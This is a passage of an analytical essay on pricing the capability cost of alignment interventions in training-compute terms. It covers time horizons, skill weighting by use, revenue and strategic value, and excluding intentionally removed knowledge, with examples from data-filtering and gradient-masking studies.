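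A time horizon can exaggerate a loss of ability in smaller models, on which developers usually test interventions. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a small model's horizon lies between 2 and 30 minutes, an intervention that reduces its ability only slightly could shorten its horizon a great deal.

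### From horizon to compute

The best way to price a shorter horizon is to measure the horizons of untreated models at several scales and find the one that matches. A developer without those models can use a published link. Ho and colleagues compared their general capability score C with METR's horizons and fitted

H = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

where H is the 50% horizon in minutes. The fit used about 60% of the models, with the rest held back to check it, and R-squared was 0.85. For single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 0.62.

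In the LLaMA families, C rises by k for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute F (this k is not the Weibull's). Combining the two relationships gives

H ∝ F^(3.69·k)

With the average k of 0.168, the exponent is 0.62, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by about 54%. A 17% shorter horizon then corresponds to a multiplier of 1.34, with a range of 1.28 to 1.51 across the three families. The filtered model in the table, with a 35% shorter horizon, would need twice the compute, like P. If the same exponent held for the 80% horizon, refusal training would have a multiplier of 1.6 on the 50% horizon and 4.0 on the 80% horizon, though more compute might not stop the refusals.

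These figures are rough. For GPT-5, the formula predicts a horizon of about three hours, a third longer than METR measured. That error is larger than the loss in the opening example. The link between C and the horizon also comes from comparing whole models, which differ in many ways. An intervention that damaged only a model's ability to fix its mistakes could shorten the horizon while barely changing C, and the formula would not capture that loss.

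Estimating the multiplier from the trend over time would make it too low, because growth in compute caused only part of that trend. Developers also improved their algorithms, their scaffolds and their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. In METR's original paper, horizons doubled about every seven months, so a 17% loss is a little under two months of progress. If training compute grew fourfold a year (an assumption for the example), it would grow by about 24% in that time, giving a multiplier of 1.24 instead of 1.34. With compute alone, horizons would have grown more slowly, so making up the loss would require increasing compute by more than 24%.

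The pace of progress can change even if compute keeps growing at the same rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was sure that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in development, but was very uncertain about that figure. Outsiders cannot check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate of the speedup is right, the same capability loss now equals about half as many months of progress,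 but the compute needed to repair it may not have fallen.

The gains from reinforcement learning have also been uneven. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but not on a test that allowed models no external tools. A developer should specify whether the extra training compute would go to pretraining or reinforcement learning. Practice on agentic tasks might restore an agent's performance with far less compute than a longer pretraining run, and the exponent of 0.62 may not reflect this because it was estimated from LLaMA models of different sizes.

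### Testing one model with and without the intervention

METR, Ord and Zhao compare different models, so their data cannot isolate how much an alignment intervention reduces an agent's performance. To measure that, a developer would give the treated and untreated models both a single-answer test and a set of agentic tasks, then use scaling curves from untreated models to convert each loss into a multiplier. If the two multipliers agree, ordinary compounding of errors can explain the agentic loss. A higher agentic multiplier would point to damage in planning, tool use or correcting mistakes.

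Both models should attempt the same agentic tasks. Suppose each model attempts 60 tasks near the horizon six times each, and results divide as they did for GPT-5, with a third of the tasks always solved, a third never solved and a third solved half the time. With β at 0.8, a 17% shorter horizon lowers success on these tasks by about 3.7 percentage points. If the models took different sets of 60 tasks, the random error in the difference would be 7.8 points, mostly because one set might be harder. If they took the same tasks, it would be 2.2 points, or 1.1 with 24 runs per task. These smaller errors cover only random variation between runs, and the loss might be different on another 60 tasks.

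Engineers should tune the scaffold as much for the treated model as for the untreated one. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer et al., 2026) treats the model and its scaffold together as the agent, because the same model can score very differently in another scaffold. If engineers tuned the scaffold to the untreated model and then reused it for the treated one, an afternoon of adjustment could remove some of the measured loss.

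### How much weight agentic work deserves

Agentic skills deserve a heavy weight because developers increasingly rely on agents for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. The survey asked enthusiastic users about losing agents altogether, but few other skills have been valued in compute at all.

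The tasks in a test suite may not represent that work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, so an intervention could damage some agentic skills much more than others. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks grade it.

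The scoring rule can change the result as much as the model does. Krsteski and colleagues collected results for 745 agents on 30 benchmarks and rescored three benchmarks that apply several checks to each task. On a set of legal tasks, agents passed 29% of the checks on average but passed every check in only 0.17% of runs. An intervention could make an agent fail a third of the checks it used to pass, and a score that requires passing every check would hardly change. The agents ranked in nearly the same order under both rules, but a compute price depends on the size of the loss as well as the ranking.

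Giving agentic work a heavy weight also makes the price more sensitive to noise in the agentic measurements. If the agentic multiplier is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and the others are exact, the geometric mean is uncertain by a factor of 1.22 when agentic work has half the weight and 1.08 when it has a fifth. At half the weight, P's price is 1.45 but could be as low as 1.19, which is below Q's 1.30. Reducing the weight would make the price look more precise without reducing the damage to the agent. It is better to set the weight by how much the work matters and to spend the testing budget on more agentic runs to reduce the noise.

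### Counting the same skill twice

Agentic tests also measure general skill, because an agent that debugs a program needs to know how to program. Krsteski and colleagues computed a capability score from their collection, which is mostly agentic but includes some mathematics and exam questions. The ranking of 74 models by this score had a correlation of 0.84 with their ranking by Epoch's general index.

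Suppose an intervention damages only coding, so that coding needs twice the compute and knowledge is unaffected. The agentic tasks consist of coding, so they also need twice the compute. The geometric mean is 1.59 with equal weights on all three, and 1.41 with equal weights on knowledge and coding alone. Including the agentic test raises coding's share of the weight from a half to two-thirds without detecting any new damage.

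That is a mistake if the weights represent abilities, because the developer has counted one ability twice. If the weights represent uses, counting both is fine, since people who ask for a short function and people who hand over a whole project both get a worse product. Adding a time horizon to Epoch's index also counts agentic ability twice, since the index already includes agentic benchmarks.

A developer who wants to count each ability once can use the treated model's losses on single-answer tests to estimate how much its agentic performance should fall, then count only the fall beyond that estimate as agentic damage. In the coding example, there is no further fall and the price is 1.41. In the lower-repair-rate example, the single-answer tests show no loss, so the whole 17% fall in the horizon counts.

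## Weighting skills by their commercial and strategic value

The right weight for agentic work depends on who will use the price to make a decision, and so does the choice between P (double the compute for agentic work) and Q (30% more compute on every task). A product manager wants to know how many customers an intervention would drive away, while a head of research wants to know how long it would delay the next model. A regulator may care about people who never pay the developer anything.

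### Customers who can leave

Leike worries in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to a rival. His example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

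His tax is extra compute for every answer, and a 10% tax could be expensive for Anthropic. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. If all of that had gone on answering customers, a 10% tax would have cost about $0.9 billion and more than doubled the operating loss of $693 million. The real cost would be lower because part of the compute went on training and research.

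Customers could notice a 10% cost increase from an alignment intervention even while models are quickly getting cheaper, because they can compare rival models. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). An intervention that added 10% to Opus 5.5's cost per task would have reduced that saving to 34%, but customers would still see the full 10% when comparing it with an equally good rival without the added cost.

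Alignment training can also win customers. Leike notes that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, which are hard to use because they aren't trained to help. Standard benchmarks don't capture this preference well, so relying on them alone can overstate the commercial cost of an intervention.

Leike thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, which don't compete for customers, depending on how much work they have to do. If every new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work, the tax must not grow much from one generation to the next. If the untaxed work costs 1% as much as developing the new system, a 1,000% tax is bearable, but a 10,000% tax would make the work cost about as much as developing the system.

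If one discovery could solve the alignment problem for good, its cost would matter only if humanity couldn't raise the money in time. Suppose the research would cost $100 million without the tax and $20 billion is available. Even if the tax made it a hundred times as expensive, the $10 billion total would be affordable. Leike worries more about delay, because if alignment research fell behind, developers would have to slow down or pause, which would be very hard to coordinate.

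### Performance, cost and date

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes performance-competitiveness (performing as well as competing systems), cost-competitiveness (costing no more to build or run) and date-competitiveness (being ready as soon). A developer that adopts P can sell a weaker agent, or it can make up the difference in performance by paying for twice as much training compute or by training for longer on the chips it has and releasing late.

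Whether delay, higher cost or lower performance hurts a project most depends on the competition. Kokotajlo sketches three futures, as illustrations rather than forecasts. In the first, an AI system improves itself so quickly that the first project to build one gains a decisive advantage. A rival system that was twice as capable and half the price would still lose if it arrived 100 days later. In the second, AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades, and designs that combine low cost with high performance win. In the third, powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and capable AI advisers matter much more than cheap ones.

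The right weights depend on which of these futures one expects. Someone who expects the first should weight skill at AI research heavily and report the days of delay an intervention causes as well as the compute it uses. Someone who expects the second can weight skills by what customers will pay for them. In the third, strategic planning deserves a large weight even if few customers pay for it. Kokotajlo adds that if systems gain only a little by dropping what humans value, doing so threatens aligned systems only where competition on cost and performance is extremely intense.

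### Shares of use

Shares of use are the easiest weights to find. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in its chat app and in Cowork, its agent for office work, by what they produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and apps, scripts and other technical work about a sixth. These shares exclude Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so they understate how much people use Claude for coding.

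Counting conversations gives a quick answer the same weight as a finished app. Among work conversations, a typical one that builds an app uses more than fifteen times as many tokens as a typical explanation. A developer who weighted tasks by tokens would therefore give building software much more weight than one who counted conversations.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) covers consumer accounts but not business accounts or software that calls the models directly. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and only about 4% concerned programming. A company that sells mainly to businesses would badly underweight coding if it used those shares as weights.

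How much people use a skill also depends on how well models can already perform it. Managers made up 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Many respondents named judgment and management as things AI lacks. Low use of a skill can therefore mean that models are too weak at it, even though people would pay for a model that did it better.

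Scientists' use of Claude shows a similar gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on an Anthropic study of 207,049 sessions. About a third of Claude sessions, and nearly half of those in Claude Code, were for data analysis, but the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

### Wages, paid projects and revenue

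Wages put a price on the work that AI might do. OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark, released in 2025, from the tasks of 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. It chose mostly digital occupations with large total wages. Professionals compared models' finished work with that of human experts. The first version gave models all the necessary material at the start, so it left out the back-and-forth in which a client explains what they want.

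A wage also measures what employers pay a person, which can differ greatly from what they would pay for an AI system's help. Anthropic found that work conversations in better-paid occupations generally use more tokens, but with large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A wage-weighted basket would give pharmacy a high weight even if pharmacists hardly used the model.

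The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Clients paid for each project as a complete job, so the prices are better evidence of value than an hourly wage. But freelance projects are a narrow part of the economy, and the benchmark excludes work that needs repeated contact with the client. The best agent at launch completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard, so no intervention could have lowered its score by more than 2.5 percentage points, however much it damaged the agent.

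Revenue is the measure closest to what a product manager wants to protect, and the number of users can be a poor guide to it. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes an Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes roughly 80% of the company's revenue to businesses.

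Revenue is hard to convert into weights for individual skills because companies sell access to a model that has all of them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies. That figure splits revenue by sales channel, and a bank that buys Claude through Amazon may use it for coding, research and customer service. A developer could split each customer's bill by type of work, but outsiders can't do this with the published figures.

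Revenue weights can also reflect the needs of very few buyers. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September. If those five mostly bought coding, their purchases alone would give coding a large weight.

### What launch tables reveal

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark results, and the benchmarks it chooses show which skills it expects buyers and the press to compare. OpenAI's table of academic benchmarks for GPT-4, from March 2023, had seven rows, including MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, and none tested agentic skills. In Anthropic's table for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, five of the nine rows tested coding agents, tool use or computer use.

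If each row counts equally and every non-agentic test has a multiplier of 1.05, P's price is 1.05 with the 2023 rows and 1.50 with the 2025 rows. The tables come from different companies, so part of the difference may reflect what each wanted to sell.

The benchmark tables that laboratories publish when they launch a model are a biased source of weights, because laboratories have a strong incentive to choose tests that make the model look good. They also drop tests that nearly every model passes, such as school arithmetic, because those tests no longer show progress. Customers still need arithmetic, though, and would be annoyed if an intervention damaged it.

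### Revenue and its sensitivity to quality

When deciding whether to adopt an intervention, a developer should weight each skill by the revenue that would change with its quality, which is revenue multiplied by its sensitivity to quality. Share of use is the wrong weight, even if measured perfectly. Millions of people may ask for recipes, but few would leave if the recipes became slightly worse. A much smaller group may run coding agents all day, pay far more and test a rival's model as soon as it comes out.

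Let r_i be the revenue that depends on task i, and e_i the fraction of that revenue the developer would lose if its model fell behind by one doubling of compute on the task. The task's cost in doublings is x_i = log2(m_i), where m_i is the task multiplier. For small losses, the intervention costs the developer about

Σ r_i·e_i·x_i

in revenue. If gains in quality attract revenue at the same rate as losses drive it away, x extra doublings of training compute bring in about x·Σ r_i·e_i. Setting the two amounts equal gives

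x = Σ r_i·e_i·x_i / Σ r_i·e_i

The compute price, 2^x, is a geometric mean of the task multipliers, with each task weighted by its revenue times its sensitivity.

Suppose agentic work accounts for 10% of a company's conversations but a third of its revenue, and that this revenue is three times as sensitive to quality as the rest. Agentic work then gets 60% of the weight. The table splits the other 40% equally between knowledge and coding. All the weights are illustrative.

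| Basis for the weights | Agentic weight | Price of P | Price of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 10% | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| Share of revenue | 33% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Revenue times sensitivity | 60% | 1.55 | 1.30 |

The ranking of P and Q reverses at a weight of about a third, so the company can choose between them by deciding whether a higher or lower weight is more plausible, without settling on an exact one.

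The sensitivity of revenue to quality is the hardest part to measure, but contracts give some indication. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and Muppidi and Hirsch report that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. A business that pays per use can immediately move a single task to a rival, while a subscriber pays the same monthly fee until they cancel, so a small loss of quality may not affect subscription revenue for months.

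Sales figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's revenue grew about 147% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, based on figures in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It grew only about 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, a figure that Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) takes from the company's amended filing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Claude had become weaker relative to rival models in practical use, which would suggest that customers are very sensitive to quality. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation, in which case the slowdown is weak evidence of how sensitive customers are.

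A developer could get better evidence by serving a slightly weaker model to a random group of customers and comparing their spending with everyone else's. A short trial would still understate the loss, because large companies take time to test a rival model and rewrite their software for it. It would also miss new customers who choose the rival from the start.

### Skills that matter before anyone uses them

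Weighting skills by current revenue can give almost no weight to a skill that will soon bring in most of the sales. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and Daily Sabah credits the company's early focus on coding with drawing business customers. A basket based on 2024 sales would not have included Claude Code. If Anthropic had used that basket to approve an intervention that damaged coding agents, the compute penalty would have looked small, but the lost sales could have been very large.

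Office work may be in a similar position now. Rijo reports that business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on Claude on average. Weighting by revenue would treat their needs as minor, but Anthropic says people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. Existing customers' spending can also grow quickly. According to the Indian Express, the company's net revenue retention of about 900% means that customers who were spending $100 one year earlier now spend roughly $900. Much of what customers pay for next year may be work they haven't yet given the model.

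Statisticians face the same difficulty when household spending changes. A Laspeyres price index uses the basket from the starting period, and a Paasche index uses the basket from the later period. With p for prices, q for quantities, 0 for the starting period and 1 for the later one, the two are

Laspeyres = Σ p1·q0 / Σ p0·q0

Paasche = Σ p1·q1 / Σ p0·q1

A developer can apply the same idea to the weights in the geometric mean. Suppose the weight on agentic skills is 10% when the company decides on P and will be 60% a year later. P's price is 1.12 with the old basket and 1.55 with the new one. If the weight rises steadily during the year in which the company sells the model, it averages 35% and P's price is 1.32. This is slightly above Q's price, but the company would have chosen P if it had used the old basket.

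The company should base the new basket on an estimate of what customers would want from the untreated model. If it adopts P and its agentic customers leave, a later survey of the remaining customers might find that agentic work makes up only 10% of the weight. P's price would again be 1.12, because the survey would miss the people P harmed. The estimate could come from a group that still has access to the untreated model or from demand across the whole market.

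Nobody knows the new basket of skills in advance, and a manager who dislikes an intervention can always predict that the skills it damages will become more valuable. A sensible safeguard is to publish the price under both the current and forecast baskets, along with the evidence for the forecast. The forecast hardly matters if the same intervention comes out ahead under both.

### Skill at AI research

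A developer also uses its own model heavily, and this use brings in no revenue. In an amended filing, Anthropic valued its internal use of Claude at the prices customers pay. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that this value first exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026. The value rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

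Anthropic argues that the gains compound because each version of Claude helps build the next. thezvi reads the filing as making this the core of the business plan. An intervention that weakens the model's research skills could therefore delay every later model, including ones that would have been better at everything customers buy.

An intervention that slows AI agents delays a project more when the agents do more of the work. Suppose agents do a quarter of the work on a new model, the stages follow one another, and an intervention makes the agents take 20% longer. A 200-day project then takes 10 more days. If agents do 90% of the work, it takes 36 more. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development by August, up from almost nothing at the start of the year (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). If that share keeps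 rising, the same intervention will cause a longer delay with each generation of models.

These figures may overstate the value of Anthropic's internal use. The company disclosed them while preparing to sell shares, when it had a strong incentive to present heavy use as a strength. They are also based on list prices, which show what customers would have paid and may be far more than the work was worth to the company. Agents can also produce more than people can use. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

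The research weight should favour skills that save people's attention. An intervention that made an agent slower but more honest about its failures could speed up research if employees then had less to check. A test that counts completed tasks per hour would record only the slowdown.

### Why a regulator or safety team may choose other weights

A regulator who imposes an intervention on every developer removes much of the commercial problem. Leike's warning about competitive markets applies where nobody enforces universal alignment standards. If all models carry the same alignment tax, customers can't avoid it by switching, except to a developer outside the regulator's reach. The price should then give less weight to the developer's risk of losing market share and more to the loss to the people who use the models.

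Revenue is a poor guide to how much users lose when an intervention weakens a skill. Anthropic classified about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations as personal on weekdays and nearly half at weekends. People also asked for emotional support and raised medical problems more often at weekends. Someone who asks a medical question on a free account adds nothing to revenue but may depend on the answer.

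The company that deleted hazardous biology had multipliers of 1.02 for coding, 1.05 for general knowledge and 1.60 for medicine. If it gives medicine 5% of the weight because few customers pay for it, and splits the rest equally, the geometric mean is 1.06. A regulator who gives medicine 40% and splits the rest equally would get 1.23. These weights are invented too, but they show how a company and a regulator could accept the same measurements and disagree about whether the overall multiplier is high.

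They may disagree even more about AI research. According to Rai, Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that using AI to build the next generation of models could pose a considerable safety risk, particularly if it speeds up progress. A regulator who shares that concern might leave AI research out of the basket, or even count a loss of skill there as a benefit. But safety work uses many of the same skills. Anthropic says it increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits as well as to write code and run experiments. An intervention that made the model worse at research could slow both AI development and safety work.

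A safety team has its own reasons to weight those skills heavily, especially finding flaws in code, reading long records of other agents' actions and designing tests. It might give little weight to the office tasks that bring in new customers. This is consistent with Leike's view that alignment research could bear a tax of 10 or 100 times, because the weights determine the size of the tax, while a separate judgment determines how large a tax is acceptable. A safety team may estimate a larger tax for P than a product manager does and still be more willing to accept it.

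A developer also does not have to use the weights that maximise profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. The Indian Express reports that the company has already put off training a powerful model over security concerns, and thezvi thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A developer with this legal form could calculate one price with revenue weights and another with weights for the affected public, and publish both before deciding.

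## Leaving out knowledge that was removed on purpose

Neither the company that deleted hazardous biology from its model nor a regulator should give that subject any weight when pricing the deletion. The training compute multipliers were 1.02 for coding, 1.05 for general knowledge, 1.60 for medicine and 50 for hazardous biology. With equal weights, their geometric mean is 3.04, which would mean the company had to triple its training compute. Without hazardous biology, the mean is 1.20. The company will never use the extra compute, because it doesn't want the model to regain that knowledge.

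### Three groups of tests

A developer can keep intended losses out of the price by sorting its tests into three groups before training:

- the forget set, which tests the knowledge that the intervention should remove;
- adjacent knowledge, which is close to the forget set but worth keeping, such as medicine;
- everything else, such as coding and history.

The price covers adjacent knowledge and everything else. The developer reports the forget set separately, where a large multiplier is a sign of success.

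Suppose a developer tests 20 equally weighted domains. A filter slows learning 7,000-fold in one forget domain and changes nothing in the other 19. The geometric mean slowdown is 7,000^(1/20), or 1.56. That looks like a 56% alignment tax, even though the filter affected only the domain it was meant to affect. A weaker filter that slowed the forget domain only 30-fold would score 1.19, so a manager who relied on this mean would choose the weaker filter, which leaves more hazardous knowledge in the model.

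The developer should report damage to adjacent knowledge separately, because an average can hide it. If one adjacent domain needs three times the compute and the other 18 kept domains are unharmed, the geometric mean of the 19 ratios is only 1.06. The developer should also assign subjects to groups before seeing any results, because moving a badly damaged subject into the forget set would reduce the measured damage.

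In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) sorted the 57 topics of the MMLU exam when they filtered out text related to biological weapons. They classed 53 topics as unrelated, and high-school and college biology as related but harmless. They left virology and a genetics topic out of both groups because these overlap heavily with the hazardous material.

### Removing medicine by document or by token

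Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold figure comes from filtering out medical knowledge, which they used as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they couldn't train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with biology as the adjacent subject, and compared two kinds of filter. A document filter deletes every page that a classifier labels as medical. A token filter keeps the page and acts only on its medical words and word fragments. It either lets the model read these tokens without learning to predict them or replaces them with a placeholder.

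The slowdown they report is the cutback, the factor by which the untreated model's compute could shrink. They estimate it by plotting the untreated models' results on logarithmic axes and joining the points with straight lines. For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold when placeholders replaced the medical tokens and around 30-fold with document filtering.

The 7,000-fold figure is probably less certain than the 30-fold one. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the 1.8-billion-parameter model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the 61-million-parameter one. A 30-fold cut in compute falls well within that range, but a 7,000-fold cut would fall below the smallest model, so the estimate would depend on extending the line beyond the range. This hardly matters for a forget set, because with either figure, the model would have lost a great deal of medical knowledge.

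Token filtering also did less damage to knowledge that was meant to stay. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with stricter and looser filters, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering raised the loss on biology articles less than document filtering did. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical.

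The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams, one used for admissions in India and one for licensing doctors in the United States. Their scores didn't fall in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects, except that token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology.

The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. According to the paper's main text, token filtering made answers a quarter as relevant and coherent and a tenth as correct, but a figure caption gives a third for relevance and coherence and as little as a twentieth for correctness. On instructions unrelated to medicine, the filtered models did almost as well as the untreated one, although that result comes from a single run.

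A developer still couldn't calculate a price from these results, because the slowdown figures are for medicine, which the price should leave out. For biology, Rathi and Radford report losses and exam scores but don't convert them into compute. Even a slight increase in loss on biology could take a lot of compute to offset if that loss falls slowly as compute grows.

### Confining biology to removable parameters

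Shilov and colleagues do convert the kept subjects into compute. They compared data filters with a technique they call selective gradient masking, which lets the model read the unwanted text but confines what it learns to a small part of the network. A gradient shows how training should adjust each parameter after reading a piece of text. The technique has six steps:

1. Reserve a few parameters in every layer for biology. In their model these were 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
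2. Divide the training text into articles labelled as biology, a sample of articles labelled as something else, and the remaining articles, which are treated as unlabelled.
3. When the model reads a biology article, calculate the gradients as usual but set them to zero outside the reserved parameters, so that only those parameters change.
4. When it reads an article from the non-biology sample, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
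5. When it reads an unlabelled article, train the whole network normally.
6. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

The technique can still work when some of the data is mislabelled. Once the reserved parameters specialise in biology, an unlabelled passage about biology mostly changes those parameters, which the developer later erases. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the erasure, their 64-million-parameter model was about as good at Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would have made it. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

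The main experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed only those articles. A strict filter also removed articles on the adjacent subjects, which were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. General knowledge covered culture, geography, history and society.

The table converts their compute penalties into multipliers, assuming that measuring in either direction gives the same figure. The last two columns are equally weighted geometric means.

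| | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge | Mean of the kept subjects | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 20 | 1.08 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| Strict filter | 25 | 3.03 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 4.0 |
| Gradient masking | 100 | 1.61 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 5.5 |

Including biology makes gradient masking appear to have the largest penalty, because it removed the most biology, even though the strict filter has a larger penalty on the knowledge worth keeping. The biology figures are also very imprecise. A penalty that rounds to 99% could be a multiplier of anything from 67 to 200, so a mean that includes it depends partly on rounding.

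The paper's two figures for the effect of masking on general knowledge, 5% and 6%, may describe the same result. A penalty of about 5.4% rounds to 5% but corresponds to a compute multiplier of 1.057, which rounds to 6% more compute. The paper doesn't offer that explanation, and using one figure instead of the other would barely change the price.

### When the price is negative

Both filters have multipliers below one for general knowledge. The untreated model would have needed 10% more compute to match the general knowledge of the model with the weak filter, and 15% more to match that of the model with the strict filter. But both filters made the model worse on adjacent subjects.

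Whether each filter saves compute or requires more of it therefore depends on the basket. With the geometric mean, the weak filter saves compute until adjacent subjects get about 57% of the weight, and the strict filter does so only until they get about 11%. Using the same measurements correctly, a company that sells a general chatbot could report that the strict filter improved its model, while a company that sells to hospitals could report serious damage.

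Shilov and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra general text that the filtered models trained on. All the models had the same compute budget, so the filtered models trained on other articles in place of the removed biology. This may not fully explain the gain from the weak filter, because deleting 3.7% of the text leaves room for only about 4% more of everything else, and the gain was equivalent to 10% more compute. The filtered model may also have had more capacity for other subjects because it wasn't storing biology. Or the estimate may be off by a few percent, since the scaling curves came from only four model sizes.

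### What to hold equal after deleting text

Deleting text from the training data frees up compute. In an equal-compute comparison, the developer uses it to train the treated model on other text, so both models process the same number of tokens. In a comparison with equal retained text, the developer trains the treated model only on the text left after the deletion, which takes less compute.

Let f be the share of training text that the filter deletes. If the treated model trains once on the remainder, it uses a fraction 1 − f of the untreated model's compute. If it then needs m times that amount to match the untreated model on some task, the total compute relative to the untreated model is

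(1 − f)·m

Suppose a filter deletes 10% of the text, and m is 1.05 for coding and 1.60 for medicine. The treated model then needs 0.945 times as much compute as the untreated model for coding and 1.44 times as much for medicine. A developer who reported 1.05 for coding would be describing a 5.5% reduction in compute as a 5% increase.

Comparing models at equal compute suits a manager with a fixed budget and plenty of spare text, because it shows which model that budget will buy. A researcher who wants to know what a model learns from the deleted text can instead keep the retained text the same for both models. The models then differ only in whether they were also trained on the deleted text, so apart from random variation, any gap in medical performance comes from the deletion.

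To keep the training set the same size after filtering, a developer needs other text to replace what was removed. In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on part of the remaining text a second time. A developer that already uses all the good text it can find would also have to repeat text, and the model may learn less from repeated text than from new text.

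Token filtering frees no compute if the medical tokens or their placeholders stay in the text, because the model still has to process them. At equal compute, document filtering therefore gets a benefit from replacement text that token filtering doesn't.

One training run can give a rough answer to both questions. The developer tests the treated model once it has trained on as much kept text as the untreated model did, and again once it has used as much compute. The first test will somewhat understate the model's ability, because developers usually make smaller training adjustments towards the end of a run, which improves the finished model.

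### Filtering text about weapons

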